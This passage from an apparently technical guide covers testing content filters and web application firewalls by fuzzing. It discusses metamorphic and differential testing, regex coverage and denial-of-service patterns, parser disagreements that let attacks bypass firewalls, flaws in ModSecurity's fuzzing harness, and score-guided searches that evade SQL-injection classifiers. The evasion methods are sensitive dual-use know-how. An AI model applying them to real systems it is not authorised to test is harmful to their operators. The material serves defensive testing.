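All of these tests depend on the rewrites keeping their meaning, and a few bad rewrites do the most damage when the filter is good. Suppose a fuzzer makes 10,000 mutants of texts that a filter rightly blocked. In 3% of them, the change has destroyed whatever made the text harmful, and the filter rightly passes them. It misses 1% of the rest:

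| | Mutants | Passed by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Now harmless | 300 | 300 |
| Still harmful | 9,700 | 97 |
| Total | 10,000 | 397 |

Of the 397 violations found with the metamorphic relation, only 97, about 24%, are real misses. A tester who counted all 397 as misses would estimate the filter's miss rate at 4% instead of 1%.

If the filter missed 20% of the harmful mutants, there would be 1,940 real misses alongside the same 300 harmless texts, and 87% of the reports would be correct. So when a test finds a high error rate, as MTTM did, most of the errors can be real despite some bad rewrites, while a low rate may come mostly from bad rewrites. The tester can also improve the mutations. If only 0.5% of the mutants became harmless, two thirds of the reports would be real misses even with the better filter.

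Some firewall tests skip this check. *Evolutionary Multi-Task Injection Testing on Web Application Firewalls* (2022) treats every input that gets past the firewall as malicious, on the grounds that even a failed attack gives the attacker useful information. This may be reasonable for an attacker probing a firewall, but it would count 397 misses in the example.

### Comparing two programs

Differential testing runs the same input through two or more programs that should agree, and reports any difference. Petsios, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *NEZHA*, built a fuzzer around this idea and changed its rule for keeping inputs to match. They illustrate the problem with two programs that check a file's version number. Program A rejects odd numbers first and then anything outside 1 to 7. Program B rejects anything outside 3 to 7 first and then odd numbers. Version 2 exposes the difference, because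 A accepts it and B doesn't. Suppose the seeds are 7, 0 and 1:

| Version | Program A | Program B | New edge in either program | New pair of paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | rejects as odd | rejects as odd | yes | yes |
| 0 | rejects as out of range | rejects as out of range | yes | yes |
| 1 | rejects as odd | rejects as out of range | no | yes |
| 2 | accepts | rejects as out of range | yes | yes |

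A fuzzer that looks only for new edges discards version 1, because earlier inputs have already covered both of its paths. But adding 1 to it gives version 2. NEZHA keeps version 1 because it is the first input to combine these two paths. Petsios and colleagues call the variety of such combinations δ-diversity and define three forms of it. The fine form records which edges an input covers in each program, and the coarse form records only how many. The output form records the combination of return values, so it works without access to the code.

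The same rule would help with the toy filter. If a developer writes a second version that strips punctuation before looking up words, "Winner! prize!" takes the path for two unlisted words in the old version and the path for two listed words in the new one. Earlier inputs have taken each path, but none has produced this combination, so the fuzzer keeps the text. It also reports the text, because the old version passes it and the new version blocks it.

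NEZHA found 778 differences, 764 of them among six libraries that check the security certificates of websites. It also found eight memory errors by using AddressSanitizer at the same time. The results most relevant to filters come from comparing the virus scanner ClamAV with standard Linux tools that read the same file formats. Petsios and colleagues found one flaw in how ClamAV handled each of two formats, and either flaw would have let arbitrary malicious files escape detection. A filter can therefore be compared with the software that will read the input after the filter has passed it, instead of with another filter.

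NEZHA's code was archived in 2019, according to Columbia University's *NEZHA* page. *The HTTP Garden* (2024) uses the fine form of NEZHA's δ-diversity to find web servers that interpret the same request differently. Such disagreements matter for firewalls because a firewall may interpret a request differently from the server it protects.

Two implementations can behave differently without either being wrong. *DiffSpec* (2024) generated 1,901 tests on which implementations of eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system, behaved differently. Some of the differences were expected, and the work uncovered four bugs. Spam filters have even more reasons to differ legitimately, since one operator may allow newsletters that another blocks.

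Agreement between two filters is weak evidence that their verdict is right, because filters trained on similar data tend to share their mistakes. Among certificate libraries, OpenSSL and its offshoot BoringSSL differed in one way, while OpenSSL and the unrelated mbedTLS differed in 33. Comparing similar programs produces fewer false reports but also fewer chances to notice an error.

Comparing two versions of one filter avoids differences of policy. The fuzzer TensorFuzz similarly compares two versions of a neural network. When the two versions of a filter disagree about a text, the tester still has to find out which is right. A text that the old version blocked and the new one passes is either a new miss or a corrected false alarm, and a text that the old version passed and the new one blocks is either a corrected miss or a new false alarm.

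### Running the text against a copy

For attacks on software, the tester can check whether a mutant still works by running it against a copy of the protected system. *AdvSQLi* (2024), a study of firewall testing, did this for SQL injection. It combined two versions of the MySQL database with three scripting set-ups to build six deliberately vulnerable web services. It sent each one about 10,000 mutants from its own tool and about as many from an older tool, then compared the results with those of the original inputs.

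All of the new tool's mutants still worked. The older tool replaced pieces of text without parsing the query, and half of its mutants had stopped working after four rounds of changes, partly because it also replaced short words inside longer ones. Without a check that the mutants still worked, every broken mutant that the firewall passed would have looked like a miss.

The copy should hold invented data, have no connection to real systems, and return to the same state before each run. Its results apply only to the software installed in it. A mutant that fails on one database may work on another, so a tester who discards it may overlook a real miss.

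This method works only for harm that a machine can observe, such as a request extracting data that it shouldn't from a test database. It can't be used to check whether a message would deceive a pensioner or insult a colleague, because no test system shows this.

### Human and model judges

For messages like these, a person or a language model has to read the text. At half a minute each, a person could read the 397 texts from the example in a little over three hours. A language model is much faster, and it can be better than the filter even if it is too slow or too expensive to read every message. Its task is also easier if it sees the original next to the mutant and only has to decide whether the harmful content has survived.

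But model judges make mistakes, which the tester has to measure against human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two figures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of false cases that it rejects. With these they correct the judge's raw result:

```
true share = (raw share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
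```

Suppose a judge reads the 397 texts that the filter passed, and correctly labels 90% of the harmful ones and 70% of the harmless ones. It then labels about 87 of the 97 real misses as harmful, but also 90 of the 300 harmless texts. That makes 177 apparent misses, or 45% of the texts, nearly twice the true share of 24%. The formula gives (0.45 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), which is 0.24 if the raw share isn't rounded first.

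The correction is only as accurate as the two figures it uses. If the tester estimated them from 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts with human labels, the formulas of Lee and colleagues give an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points in either direction. The real share could then be between 10% and 38%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on the outputs of different models, and the same problem arises when comparing two filters. One filter might mainly pass garbled texts and the other mainly polite scams, and the judge could be much better at assessing one kind of text than the other. If the filters perform similarly, a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

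A judge may also share the weaknesses of the tool it checks. Pinneri and Louizos used the same small model to write paraphrases and to check them. When they tested the model on a standard collection of sentence pairs, more than 90% of the pairs it accepted as closely similar were in fact closely similar. Several bad paraphrases in every hundred could still get through.

### False alarms

A search that starts only from blocked texts measures how often a filter lets malicious texts through, but not how often it blocks legitimate ones, which is often the more frequent error. For example, if 100 of 10,000 incoming messages are malicious and the filter misjudges 1% of each kind, it lets one malicious message through and blocks 99 legitimate ones.

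*WAPP* (2026), a system that learns from normal traffic which values a firewall should allow, shows that testing a filter only for missed attacks can be misleading. The system scores each rule by the evidence behind it. In a rehearsal with 108 legitimate values, the rules with little evidence blocked 60, and the rules with more evidence blocked none. All of the rules stopped every genuine attack, so they would have looked equally good in a test for misses alone. The score that separates the two groups came from the same data, so it needs checking on other traffic.

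To search for false alarms, a fuzzer can mutate harmless texts that the filter passes and report any mutant that it blocks. These reports are usually easier to trust than reports of missed scams, because a random change is much more likely to destroy a scam than to create one. If 10 of 10,000 mutants became harmful and the filter blocked those 10 and 1% of the rest, about 100 of the 110 reports would be false alarms. The reports are less reliable when the fuzzer inserts words from the filter's own list, since the result may really read like a scam.

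The example with 397 passed texts assumed that the filter passes all 300 mutants that have become harmless. If the filter still blocked 50 of them, those 50 would be false alarms, but a relation that expects the verdict to stay the same would not report them. To find such cases, the tester also has to send the judge a sample of the texts that are still blocked.

### Why every mutant needs the check

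The input that the toy filter missed took a path the fuzzer had already covered, so the verdict check has to run on every mutant, including those the fuzzer discards. NEZHA tests for differences between programs and for new behaviour in separate steps, so it can report an input without keeping it.

Checking every mutant takes little time if the fuzzer first compares the verdict the filter has already returned with the expected one. At 500 runs a second, it gets through the 10,000 mutants in 20 seconds, and only the 397 that passed the filter go on to the test system or the judge.

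The expected verdict should come from the original seed, not from the mutant's parent. Once a text that the filter wrongly passed enters the corpus, its mutants usually pass too. If the fuzzer compared them with their parent, it would find no change and report none of them.

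## Fuzzing keyword lists, regular expressions and parsers

The toy filter checks for its two listed words in its own code, so a match shows up as a jump to a different block. Most real filters instead compile the list into a table, because comparing each word of a message with 10,000 listed words in turn would be slow. They compile regular expressions into a table or a short program. A few lines of engine code then step through the table or program, and those lines are the same whatever the rules contain. Ordinary code coverage therefore shows how much of the engine a fuzzer has tested, but almost nothing about the rules.

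### A blocklist as an automaton

An automaton consists of numbered states and a table that gives the next state for each state and character. Suppose a filter blocks any text that contains "prize" or "winner", even inside a longer word. Its automaton needs 12 states, one for the start and one for each further letter of a listed word:

```
0 start
1 p    2 pr    3 pri    4 priz    5 prize (match)
6 w    7 wi    8 win    9 winn    10 winne    11 winner (match)
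```

From state 3, a "z" leads to state 4, a "p" to state 1, a "w" to state 6 and any other character back to state 0. The engine is very short:

```
state = 0
for each character in the text:
    state = table[state][character]
    if state is a match: return "block"
return "pass"
```

Suppose a fuzzer tries four texts in this order:

| Text | States | New in the engine's code | New transitions |
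|---|---|---|---|
| hello | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | everything except the "block" line | 0→0 |
| pride | 0 1 2 3 0 0 | nothing | 0→1, 1→2, 2→3, 3→0 |
| prizm | 0 1 2 3 4 0 | nothing | 3→4, 4→0 |
| prize | 0 1 2 3 4 5 | the "block" line | 4→5 |

With code coverage, the fuzzer discards "pride" and "prizm" because the loop runs five times for every five-letter text that passes. The fuzzer therefore has to guess all five letters of "prize" at once. Comparison logging doesn't help, because the engine never compares the text with the word "prize".

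The tester can fix this by treating the states like blocks of code and adding a line to the loop that increments a counter for each pair of old and new states. The automaton has 39 such transitions: three from the start and four from each of the nine states in the middle of a word. The fuzzer now keeps "pride" and "prizm", and it can find "prize" one letter at a time.

The number of counters grows with the list. An automaton built from 10,000 seven-letter words has up to 70,001 states, or fewer if many words begin with the same letters. That could exceed the 65,536 counters in AFL's original table, in which case the tester needs a larger table or has to fuzz the list in parts.

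Counting transitions also leads the fuzzer to keep some texts that help find misses. The corpus gets one text for every place where a text can depart from a listed word, such as "prixe", which departs from "prize" after three letters. Deliberate misspellings depart in the same places. But the fuzzer keeps only the first text for each transition, and words that are not on the list have no states of their own.

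False alarms can also come from inputs that take only transitions a thorough fuzzer has already covered. For example, the filter blocks "breadwinner" and "prized" because they contain listed words. A fuzzer that fully covers the automaton has triggered every rule, but it may not have tried the contexts in which a rule is wrong.

### How much of a pattern developers test

A regular expression can also be converted into an automaton, so the same counts can measure how well a set of test texts covers a pattern. Wang and Stolee (2018) used three measures in *How Well Are Regular Expressions Tested in the Wild?* Node coverage is the share of states that the texts visit, edge coverage is the share of transitions they take, and edge-pair coverage is the share of possible pairs of consecutive transitions they take.

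Their worked example is `\d+`, which matches one or more digits. Google's RE2 library turns it into an automaton with five states: the start, one digit read, two or more digits read, match, and error. It has seven transitions and eight pairs. Coverage rises as follows when a tester adds one text after another:

| Text added | Matches | Nodes | Edges | Edge pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 60% | 28.6% | 12.5% |
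| 1001 | yes | 80% | 71.4% | 62.5% |
| u | no | 100% | 85.7% | 62.5% |
| 100u | no | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Covering the last two pairs takes two more texts, "1u" and "11u", which brings the total to six for this three-character pattern. Two texts, one that matches and one that doesn't, would give complete ordinary branch coverage of the surrounding program.

Wang and Stolee monitored the test suites of 1,225 Java projects as they ran. The projects matched text against a regular expression at 18,426 places in their code, and the tests reached only 3,093 of these (16.8%). The 15,096 patterns that the tests reached had a median of two test texts each, and 42% had only one. For 73% of these patterns, either all the texts matched or none did. On average, the tests covered 59% of nodes, 29% of edges and 24% of edge pairs, excluding patterns that no test reached.

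Adding more matching texts raised coverage only slightly. On 7,926 of the patterns, Wang and Stolee compared the developers' matching texts with texts from Rex, a tool that generates strings for a given pattern. The developers' texts covered 33.8% of edges on average, and the same number of texts from Rex covered 33.6%. Ten times as many texts from Rex covered only 36.9%. Rex generates only matching texts, so its texts never reach the error state, and it doesn't use coverage to choose the next text.

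The figures are eight years old and describe Java projects in general, not filters. In a later thesis, *Analyses of Regular Expression Usage in Software Development*, Wang examined 356 merged code changes involving regular expressions and found that the most common problem was a pattern that matched something other than what the developer intended. One example from the 2018 study is `\d+\.d+` in a plug-in for the build tool Maven. The developer left out a backslash, so the pattern matches "3.d" but not "3.5".

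*MUTREX* measures tests by how well they expose such slips. It makes slightly altered copies of a pattern and looks for texts on which a copy and the original disagree. If one copy restored the missing backslash, "3.5" would be such a text, and a developer would see at once that the original gets it wrong. A person still has to decide whether each text should match, but the method keeps the number of texts small.

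### Patterns that take too long

A regular expression can also fail by taking too long. The standard libraries of Java, Python, Perl, Ruby and JavaScript use backtracking matchers, which return to the last choice whenever a partial match fails.

Programs use the pattern `\s+$` to find and trim spaces at the end of a text. Suppose a message contains three spaces in a row, followed by a letter. The matcher starts at the first space, matches all three, and checks whether the text ends there. It doesn't, so the matcher drops one space and checks again, then drops another and checks a third time. Starting over from the second space takes two more checks, and starting from the third takes one. That makes six checks, and a run of n spaces takes n(n+1)/2.

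Some patterns are much worse. In `^(a+)+b`, one repetition contains another, so the matcher can divide a run of "a"s into groups in many ways. If no "b" follows, it tries them all and looks for a "b" after every group. That takes seven checks for "aaa", and each additional "a" roughly doubles the number.

| Length of the run | Checks for `\s+$` | Checks for `^(a+)+b` |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
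| 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |
| 40 | 820 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 100,000 | about 5 billion | more than any computer could finish |

At 100 million checks a second, the nested pattern would take three hours on 40 letters, and the trimming pattern would take 50 seconds on 100,000 spaces. Limiting messages to 10,000 characters would cut the trimming time to half a second but would not help with the nested pattern. These estimates assume a plain matcher, and some engines have shortcuts that avoid part of the work.

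A rule with this kind of fault caused Cloudflare's 2019 outage, and *Theory and Patterns for Avoiding Regex Denial of Service* (2022) also lists an outage at the programmers' forum Stack Overflow.

### Searching for slow texts with bytecode coverage

Many backtracking engines translate a pattern into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and run it in an interpreter. Simplified, the bytecode for `^ab*$`, which matches an "a" followed by any number of "b"s, is:

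```
1  read a character; if it is not "a", fail
2  if the text has ended, succeed
3  read a character; if it is "b", go to 2, otherwise fail
```

Lines 1 and 3 both compare a character, so they run the same code in the interpreter, and a fuzzer that measures coverage of the interpreter cannot distinguish them. *Regulator* (McLaughlin, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) measures coverage in the bytecode instead. It adds about 200 lines of code to Irregexp, the regular expression engine in Chrome, Firefox and Node.js, to count how often each branch in the bytecode goes each way.

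The fuzzer Regulator keeps a mutant if its whole path is new and it takes at least one branch more times than any stored text does. AFL would put 47 and 48 passes through a loop in the same bucket, but Regulator keeps the text with 48 if the previous maximum was 47. The corpus therefore moves towards both new parts of the pattern and slower texts.

The fuzzer also records which character the engine read before each branch. One of its mutations picks a branch and replaces that character with one that would send the engine the other way. This helps with patterns such as `abcd(x|\w)*y`, where the slow part comes after "abcd", because random changes would take a long time to produce those four letters.

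Regulator then turns a slow text into a proof that the pattern is slow:

1. The fuzzer looks for the text of a fixed length, 200 characters in the main experiments, that makes the engine execute the most instructions.
2. A second program takes each substring of this text in turn, repeats it many times and counts the instructions again. For the promising substrings, it measures 20 different numbers of repetitions and fits a linear, a power and an exponential curve to the results.
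3. A third program builds a long text from the steepest curve and times it. Regulator reports the pattern only if a text of less than a million characters keeps the engine busy for at least ten seconds.

The last step is an oracle that needs no human judgement, and it removes false reports by design. McLaughlin and colleagues compared Regulator with five tools that analyse a model of the pattern, allowing each up to ten minutes per pattern. NFAA came second on all four collections:

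| Source of the patterns | Patterns | Proved slow by Regulator | Proved slow by NFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python projects | 13,597 | 2,156 | 738 |
| RegExLib, a website for sharing patterns | 2,990 | 519 | 279 |
| Snort, which checks network traffic against rules | 10,037 | 2,172 | 831 |
| JavaScript packages | 42,743 | 5,954 | 813 |

The modelling tools did poorly partly because real patterns use features that their models leave out. Regulator runs the real engine, so it supports every feature the engine does. However, the Snort figures may not apply to Snort itself, because Snort runs its patterns on other engines, where a pattern that is slow in Irregexp may be fast.

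A comparison with PerfFuzz, a general-purpose fuzzer for slow inputs that measured the interpreter's own code instead of the bytecode, better isolates the value of bytecode coverage. Both fuzzers had five minutes per pattern on the first three collections, and the same follow-up program processed their texts. Regulator's texts led to 8,713 patterns with a proven delay of ten seconds, compared with 4,224 for PerfFuzz. The two fuzzers also mutate texts differently, so not all of the gain comes from the coverage measure.

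The ten-second criterion includes patterns that are slow only on long texts. Half of the slow patterns needed a text of 65 kilobytes or more, so a filter that reads only the first 10,000 characters of a message would avoid at least half of the delays. Other patterns are slow on very short texts. One pattern, in a JavaScript library with about 10 million downloads a month, trimmed line breaks from the start and end of a text. It took 14 seconds to process a two-character sequence repeated 25 times, and each further repetition doubled the time. When McLaughlin and colleagues published their paper, maintainers had fixed 10 of the reported faults, and six of the faults had received numbers in the public register of vulnerabilities.

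Operators can switch to an engine that doesn't backtrack. RE2 and Rust's standard engine guarantee a running time proportional to the length of the text, but they don't support some features, such as requiring the same word to appear twice. Even these engines can slow down on counted repetitions. The pattern `a.{100}b` matches an "a" and a "b" with exactly 100 characters between them. An automaton has to track which of the last 101 characters were "a", which allows up to 2^101 combinations. Engines therefore usually build states only when a text needs them, and matching is slow when a text needs a new state at almost every character. *Counting in Regexes Considered Harmful* presents a generator for such texts and uses it to slow down Snort with Hyperscan, a fast matching library. Testers should therefore fuzz for slow texts whichever engine the filter uses.

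Some filters, such as Coraza, an open-source firewall engine written in Go, can also skip the full regular expression when a quick check shows that the input cannot match. This saves time in operation, but random texts almost never pass the check, so a tester who wants to fuzz the patterns themselves can turn it off.

### When the filter and the application read different things

A filter that has to handle a format, such as a web form, first parses the message to find the text that its rules should check. The application behind the filter parses the same bytes again, usually with different software. If the two parsers produce different results, the filter checks different text from what the application uses.

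Take this harmless JSON message, which gives the field "note" twice:

```
{"note": "good morning", "note": "see you at nine"}
```

The JSON standard doesn't settle which value a program should use when an object contains the same key twice. Suppose the first value is "good morning" and the last is "see you at nine". If the filter uses the first and the application uses the last, the filter checks "good morning" and the application stores "see you at nine". This can happen without either program crashing, and with every rule working as its author intended. Fuzzing the filter alone cannot reveal the fault, because it arises from the two programs reading the same input differently.

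*WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) searched for such disagreements between five web application firewalls and popular web frameworks, which applications use to read requests. Its fuzzer generated requests from grammars for JSON, XML and multipart forms, which websites use for file uploads. Each request carried a simple attack that the firewalls were known to block. The fuzzer changed everything except the attack, including the headers, the separators between parts and the field names. It didn't use coverage, since it treated the firewalls and frameworks as black boxes.

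Akhavani and colleagues counted a bypass only if the attack was still intact after the framework behind the firewall parsed the request. Firewalls often let through malformed requests that they cannot parse. Without this check, more than half of the mutated requests would have counted as bypasses, although no framework could have used them.

The fuzzer sent 373,670 requests in several hours. Akhavani and colleagues then removed the changes each bypass didn't need, which left 1,207 distinct bypasses: 557 with JSON, 351 with multipart forms and 299 with XML. The total counts each pair of firewall and framework separately, so one weakness can appear several times. The bypasses fall into 24 classes according to the kind of change, and every framework accepted at least one bypass.

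The abstract lists Amazon's firewall among those bypassed, but the results show no bypass for it. The other four vendors or projects responded as follows:

| Firewall | Response to the report |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud Armor | rated the report as high priority and paid a reward |
| Cloudflare | confirmed the bypasses and said it was working on a fix |
| Microsoft Azure | acknowledged them and pointed to a newer rule set, already replacing the tested one, that addresses them |
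| ModSecurity | acknowledged all of the reported bypasses |

A site can be exposed through a format that its own forms don't use. Akhavani and colleagues took 100 "forgot password" pages, excluded about half for reasons such as language, and resubmitted simple forms in the multipart format. More than 90% of the sites accepted both the original and multipart versions.

As a defence, Akhavani and colleagues built a program that sits in front of the firewall and parses multipart forms strictly according to the standard. It rejects forms that break the rules or use outdated features and rewrites the rest in a uniform way, so the firewall and the application are unlikely to interpret them differently. Of 63 bypasses sampled from all 12 multipart classes, it rejected 55 and rewrote eight, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all eight. They checked for false alarms using only valid forms from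 the test suites of three software projects. Real browsers and old client programs may send less tidy forms, and a strict parser would block their users.

HTML sanitisers have the same problem. A sanitiser removes dangerous parts from a text, such as a formatted comment, before a website displays it. It has to parse the HTML as the reader's browser later will. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) tested 11 sanitisers in five programming languages with a generator for HTML fragments that are hard to parse, and automatically bypassed nine of them. In some cases, the sanitiser itself made harmless markup dangerous, which a test that checks only the input would miss. The generator also showed that all 11 removed harmless content by mistake.

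Such faults continue to appear in firewall engines. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-52747*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, ModSecurity removed line breaks from form fields before its rules checked them, while many applications keep them. A rule that depended on a line break could therefore miss an attack until version 3.0.16 fixed the fault. OSV's *CVE-2025-29914* (2025) describes a similar error in Coraza, which worked out the wrong file name for certain unusual web addresses. A tester could look for both faults by sending the same request to the firewall and a web framework and comparing the values each extracts. This comparison is an exact oracle and needs no attack, so it can run on ordinary mutated requests.

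### Fuzzing the firewall engines themselves

Engines such as ModSecurity are written in C or C++ and contain many small functions that decode and compare text, the kind of code AFL was made for. LevelBlue's *ModSecurity version 3* describes how the firewall's maintainers at the time added AFL to their tests. They fuzzed each transformation, such as converting text to lower case, and each operator, such as a string comparison, separately from the rest of the engine. The post reports no bugs found this way.

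The code that passes AFL's inputs to the firewall, ModSecurity's *afl_fuzzer.cc*, contains a mistake that would have prevented most finds. It reads up to 128 bytes from AFL and then builds the text with this expression:

```
std::string(read_bytes, 128)
```

Here `read_bytes` is the number of bytes that arrived, not the bytes themselves. In C++, the expression produces that many copies of character number 128. If AFL sends "good morning", the firewall gets the same character 12 times. Only the length of AFL's input made a difference, so the whole campaign could test at most 129 different texts, including the empty one.

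The code also uses the previous run's text as the rule's parameter, so the same input can take a different path depending on what ran before it. This violates the condition that the same text always produces the same counts. The section that would send whole requests, including their bodies, through the firewall is switched off, so the campaign didn't reach the form parser either.

The mistake had lasted for years when a GitHub user, Easton97-Jens (2026), proposed a correction in May 2026 in *Fix AFL++ fuzzing harness input handling & add security workflows*, describing the old code's result as "ineffective fuzzing (no real coverage)". A tester can catch this kind of mistake in minutes by planting a crash that depends on a particular word and checking that the fuzzer reaches it.

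Several vulnerabilities that came to light in 2026 were in functions that this code had been calling all along. They show what a working campaign could have found, and also what it would have missed:

| Function | Fault | Could the old code have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| removeComments | reads memory beyond the end of the text | no, because its texts never contained a comment |
| hexDecode, and operators that look for identity numbers | crash | possibly, if the crash depends only on the text's length |
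| utf8toUnicode | wrong output on 32-bit systems | no, because the function doesn't crash and nothing checked its output |

The fault in removeComments, which stack.watch's *OWASP Modsecurity* lists under November 2026, is a typical target for AFL with AddressSanitizer. ModSecurity (2026) announced the two crashes in April and warned that attackers could use them to disrupt a service. They affect only version 3 installations whose rules use the affected functions.

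A crash check would not have found the utf8toUnicode fault, even with the right inputs. According to OSV's *BIT-modsecurity-2026-52761* (2026), the function limits the length of its output by the size of a memory address instead of the size of the output buffer. An address is eight bytes on a 64-bit system, which is enough, but only four on a 32-bit system, where the function cuts short any character code longer than three hexadecimal digits. Rules that rely on the converted text can then miss attacks. Every version from 3.0.0 to 3.0.15 had the fault. Comparing the outputs of a 32-bit and a 64-bit build would expose it, but only if the test texts include characters with longer codes, such as Chinese ones. Common accented letters would not reveal it because their codes have only two or three digits.

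Coraza avoids most memory errors because Go checks memory accesses, but its code can still stop the program. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-40586* (2023), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how a malformed content type in a request shut down the whole application because Coraza called a logging function that ends the program after writing its message. The maintainers fixed this in version 3.0.1, and Coraza's build tools now include a fuzzing command.

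## Searching with only the filter's score or verdict

Code coverage is unavailable for a rented firewall and nearly useless for a neural classifier. The tester often sees only a verdict, sometimes with a score, so the search needs a different rule for deciding which mutants to keep.

A fitness search keeps mutants whose scores are closer to the wrong verdict. A novelty search, such as coverage-guided fuzzing, keeps mutants that differ from earlier ones, whatever their scores. A tester who can't see the code or a network's activations has to judge that difference by something else, such as the words in the text or the filter's response.

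### How a fitness search gets stuck

Suppose a classifier blocks every text with a score of 0.50 or more, and gives these scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Winner, claim your prize | 0.90 |
| Victor, claim your prize | 0.93 |
| Winner, claim your award | 0.91 |
| Victor, claim your award | 0.40 |

A fitness search that starts from the top row and changes one word at a time never reaches the bottom row, which is two changes away. "Victor" and "award" each worsen the score on their own, so the search discards both mutants. Accepting equal scores would let the search cross a flat stretch, but it would not help here because the score has to rise before it can fall.

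A novelty search keeps "Victor, claim your prize" because no stored text contains "Victor". It later replaces "prize" with "award" and finds that the filter misses "Victor, claim your award".

The drawback of a novelty search is the number of texts it keeps. In a 20-word message with ten possible synonyms for each word, there are 200 ways to change one word and 19,000 ways to change two. If each change in the right pair lowered the score, a fitness search would need at most 200 tries to find the first change and 190 to find the second. A novelty search has no guidance on which of the 19,000 pairs to try, so it would need about 9,500 tries on average to find one particular pair. A tester can combine the two methods by storing mutants that are novel and generating more new mutants from those with better scores.

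### Following the score: WAF-A-MoLE

Demetrio and Costa (2020), in *WAF-A-MoLE*, used a fitness search to test firewalls that detect SQL injection with machine learning. Such a classifier returns its confidence, between 0 and 1, that a query is an attack. The tool starts from an attack that the classifier blocks, and works like this:

```
queue = the starting query with its confidence

repeat until some query is at or below the threshold:
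    parent = query in queue with the lowest confidence
             (an older one if that query is stuck)
    mutant = mutate(parent)
    if confidence(mutant) < confidence(parent):
        add mutant to queue
```

The seven kinds of mutation change how a query is written but are meant to preserve what it does. For example, they change the case of keywords, the white space, the comments or the way numbers are written, or add a condition that is always true. They are fast because they use regular expressions instead of a full parser. Changing text without parsing it can break a query, so a tester should still run the mutated queries against a test database.

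Because the tool queues only mutants that improve on their parent, it would fail on the "Victor" example. Its queue would hold only the original text, so there would be no older text to return to. Demetrio and Costa acknowledge this risk and report that it didn't stop the tool in their experiments.

They tested nine classifiers, starting from a single attack that all nine blocked with full confidence. For each classifier, they compared one guided run with the best of 100 runs that applied the same mutations at random.

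| Classifier | What it examines | Accuracy on 16,000 queries | Random mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAF-Brain, a neural network | runs of five characters | 98.3% | quickly lowered its confidence |
| Four classifiers based on token counts | how often each kind of token occurs | 50.2% for naive Bayes, 97.8% to 98.8% for the others | did well against them |
| Four versions of SQLiGoT | a graph of neighbouring tokens | 90.5% to 96.4% | failed |

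The guided run got past all nine, so the score mattered most for SQLiGoT, where 100 random runs together achieved nothing. Demetrio and Costa explain that random changes left the query on a plateau of high confidence. The score must still have varied somewhat on that plateau, or the guided search would have had nothing to follow.

The 100 random runs make this a demanding comparison, but it used only one starting query and one guided run per classifier, so it doesn't show how much the results vary. The classifiers may also have been easier to fool than commercial ones. The detectors' makers did not share their training data, so Demetrio and Costa generated their own, and for the token-count classifiers 20,000 harmless queries came to only 768 distinct examples. The naive Bayes classifier barely worked as a filter, since its accuracy and detection rate imply that it blocked about 98% of harmless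 queries.

### When the filter returns only pass or block

When a filter returns only a verdict, a fitness search can't tell which blocked texts are closer to passing. Appelt, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) solved this in *A Machine Learning-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Testing Web Application Firewalls* by learning a score from earlier verdicts. Their tool, ML-Driven, generates a varied set of SQL injection attacks from a grammar and sends them to the firewall. It then cuts each attack's grammar tree into pieces and trains a decision tree to predict from these pieces whether an attack will pass. The predicted chance of passing is the fitness score.

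Suppose 12 of the attacks so far contained both piece A and piece B, and nine of them passed. The decision tree would give a new attack with both pieces a 75% chance of passing, even if attacks with only one of them rarely pass.

ML-Driven can't learn until it has seen both verdicts. A well-configured firewall blocks nearly every attack, so the tool may spend many requests on random attacks before one passes. Amouei, Rezvani and Fateh (2023) designed the method in *RAT* to learn from blocked attacks alone. Their tool chooses attacks from a fixed collection instead of writing new ones. It first divides the collection into clusters of similar attacks, because the attacks that pass tend to resemble each other.

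Within a cluster, RAT gives a low score to inputs that share little with the blocked ones, and sends the input with the lowest score next. The example that Amouei and colleagues give has four inputs made of fragments, here called A to D. The firewall has already blocked inputs 1 and 2:

| | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 (blocked) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Input 2 (blocked) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
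| Total in blocked inputs | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Weight of the fragment | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.693 | 1.386 | |
| Input 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.98 |
| Input 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |

A fragment's weight is the natural logarithm of the number of inputs divided by the number that contain the fragment, so rarer fragments have higher weights. For each fragment in an input, RAT multiplies the weight by the fragment's total in the blocked inputs, then adds up the results. Input 3 gets 1 × 0.288 + 1 × 0.693 + 0 × 1.386, or 0.98, so RAT sends it before input 4. If input 3 passes, RAT stops counting B, C and D against other inputs.

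RAT chooses clusters with a simple form of reinforcement learning. A cluster gains 1 point for each input that passes and loses half a point for each one that is blocked. At first, RAT picks a cluster at random 90% of the time and otherwise takes the one with the best average. The random share falls to about 55% after 100 turns and 12% after 400. The random picks serve the same purpose as novelty, since they lead the search into clusters it has tested little.

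Amouei and colleagues tried this on two open-source firewalls, ModSecurity and NAXSI, with about 2.4 million SQL injection attacks. They had first sent the whole collection to both firewalls, so they knew that fewer than one attack in 1,000 would pass. Within 30,000 requests, RAT found on average 95% of the passing attacks on ModSecurity and all of them on NAXSI. ML-Driven found at most 49% on ModSecurity and 77% on NAXSI. Random choice should find about 1.2% on average, because 30,000 requests cover that share of the collection.

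On a weakly configured firewall that protects a real educational service, RAT needed 2.8 requests for each attack that passed, compared with 4.1 for ML-Driven and 13.6 for random choice. But RAT averaged 7.6 failures before its first success, compared with 4.9 for random choice, so a tester who wants only one example gains nothing from a careful search when many attacks pass.

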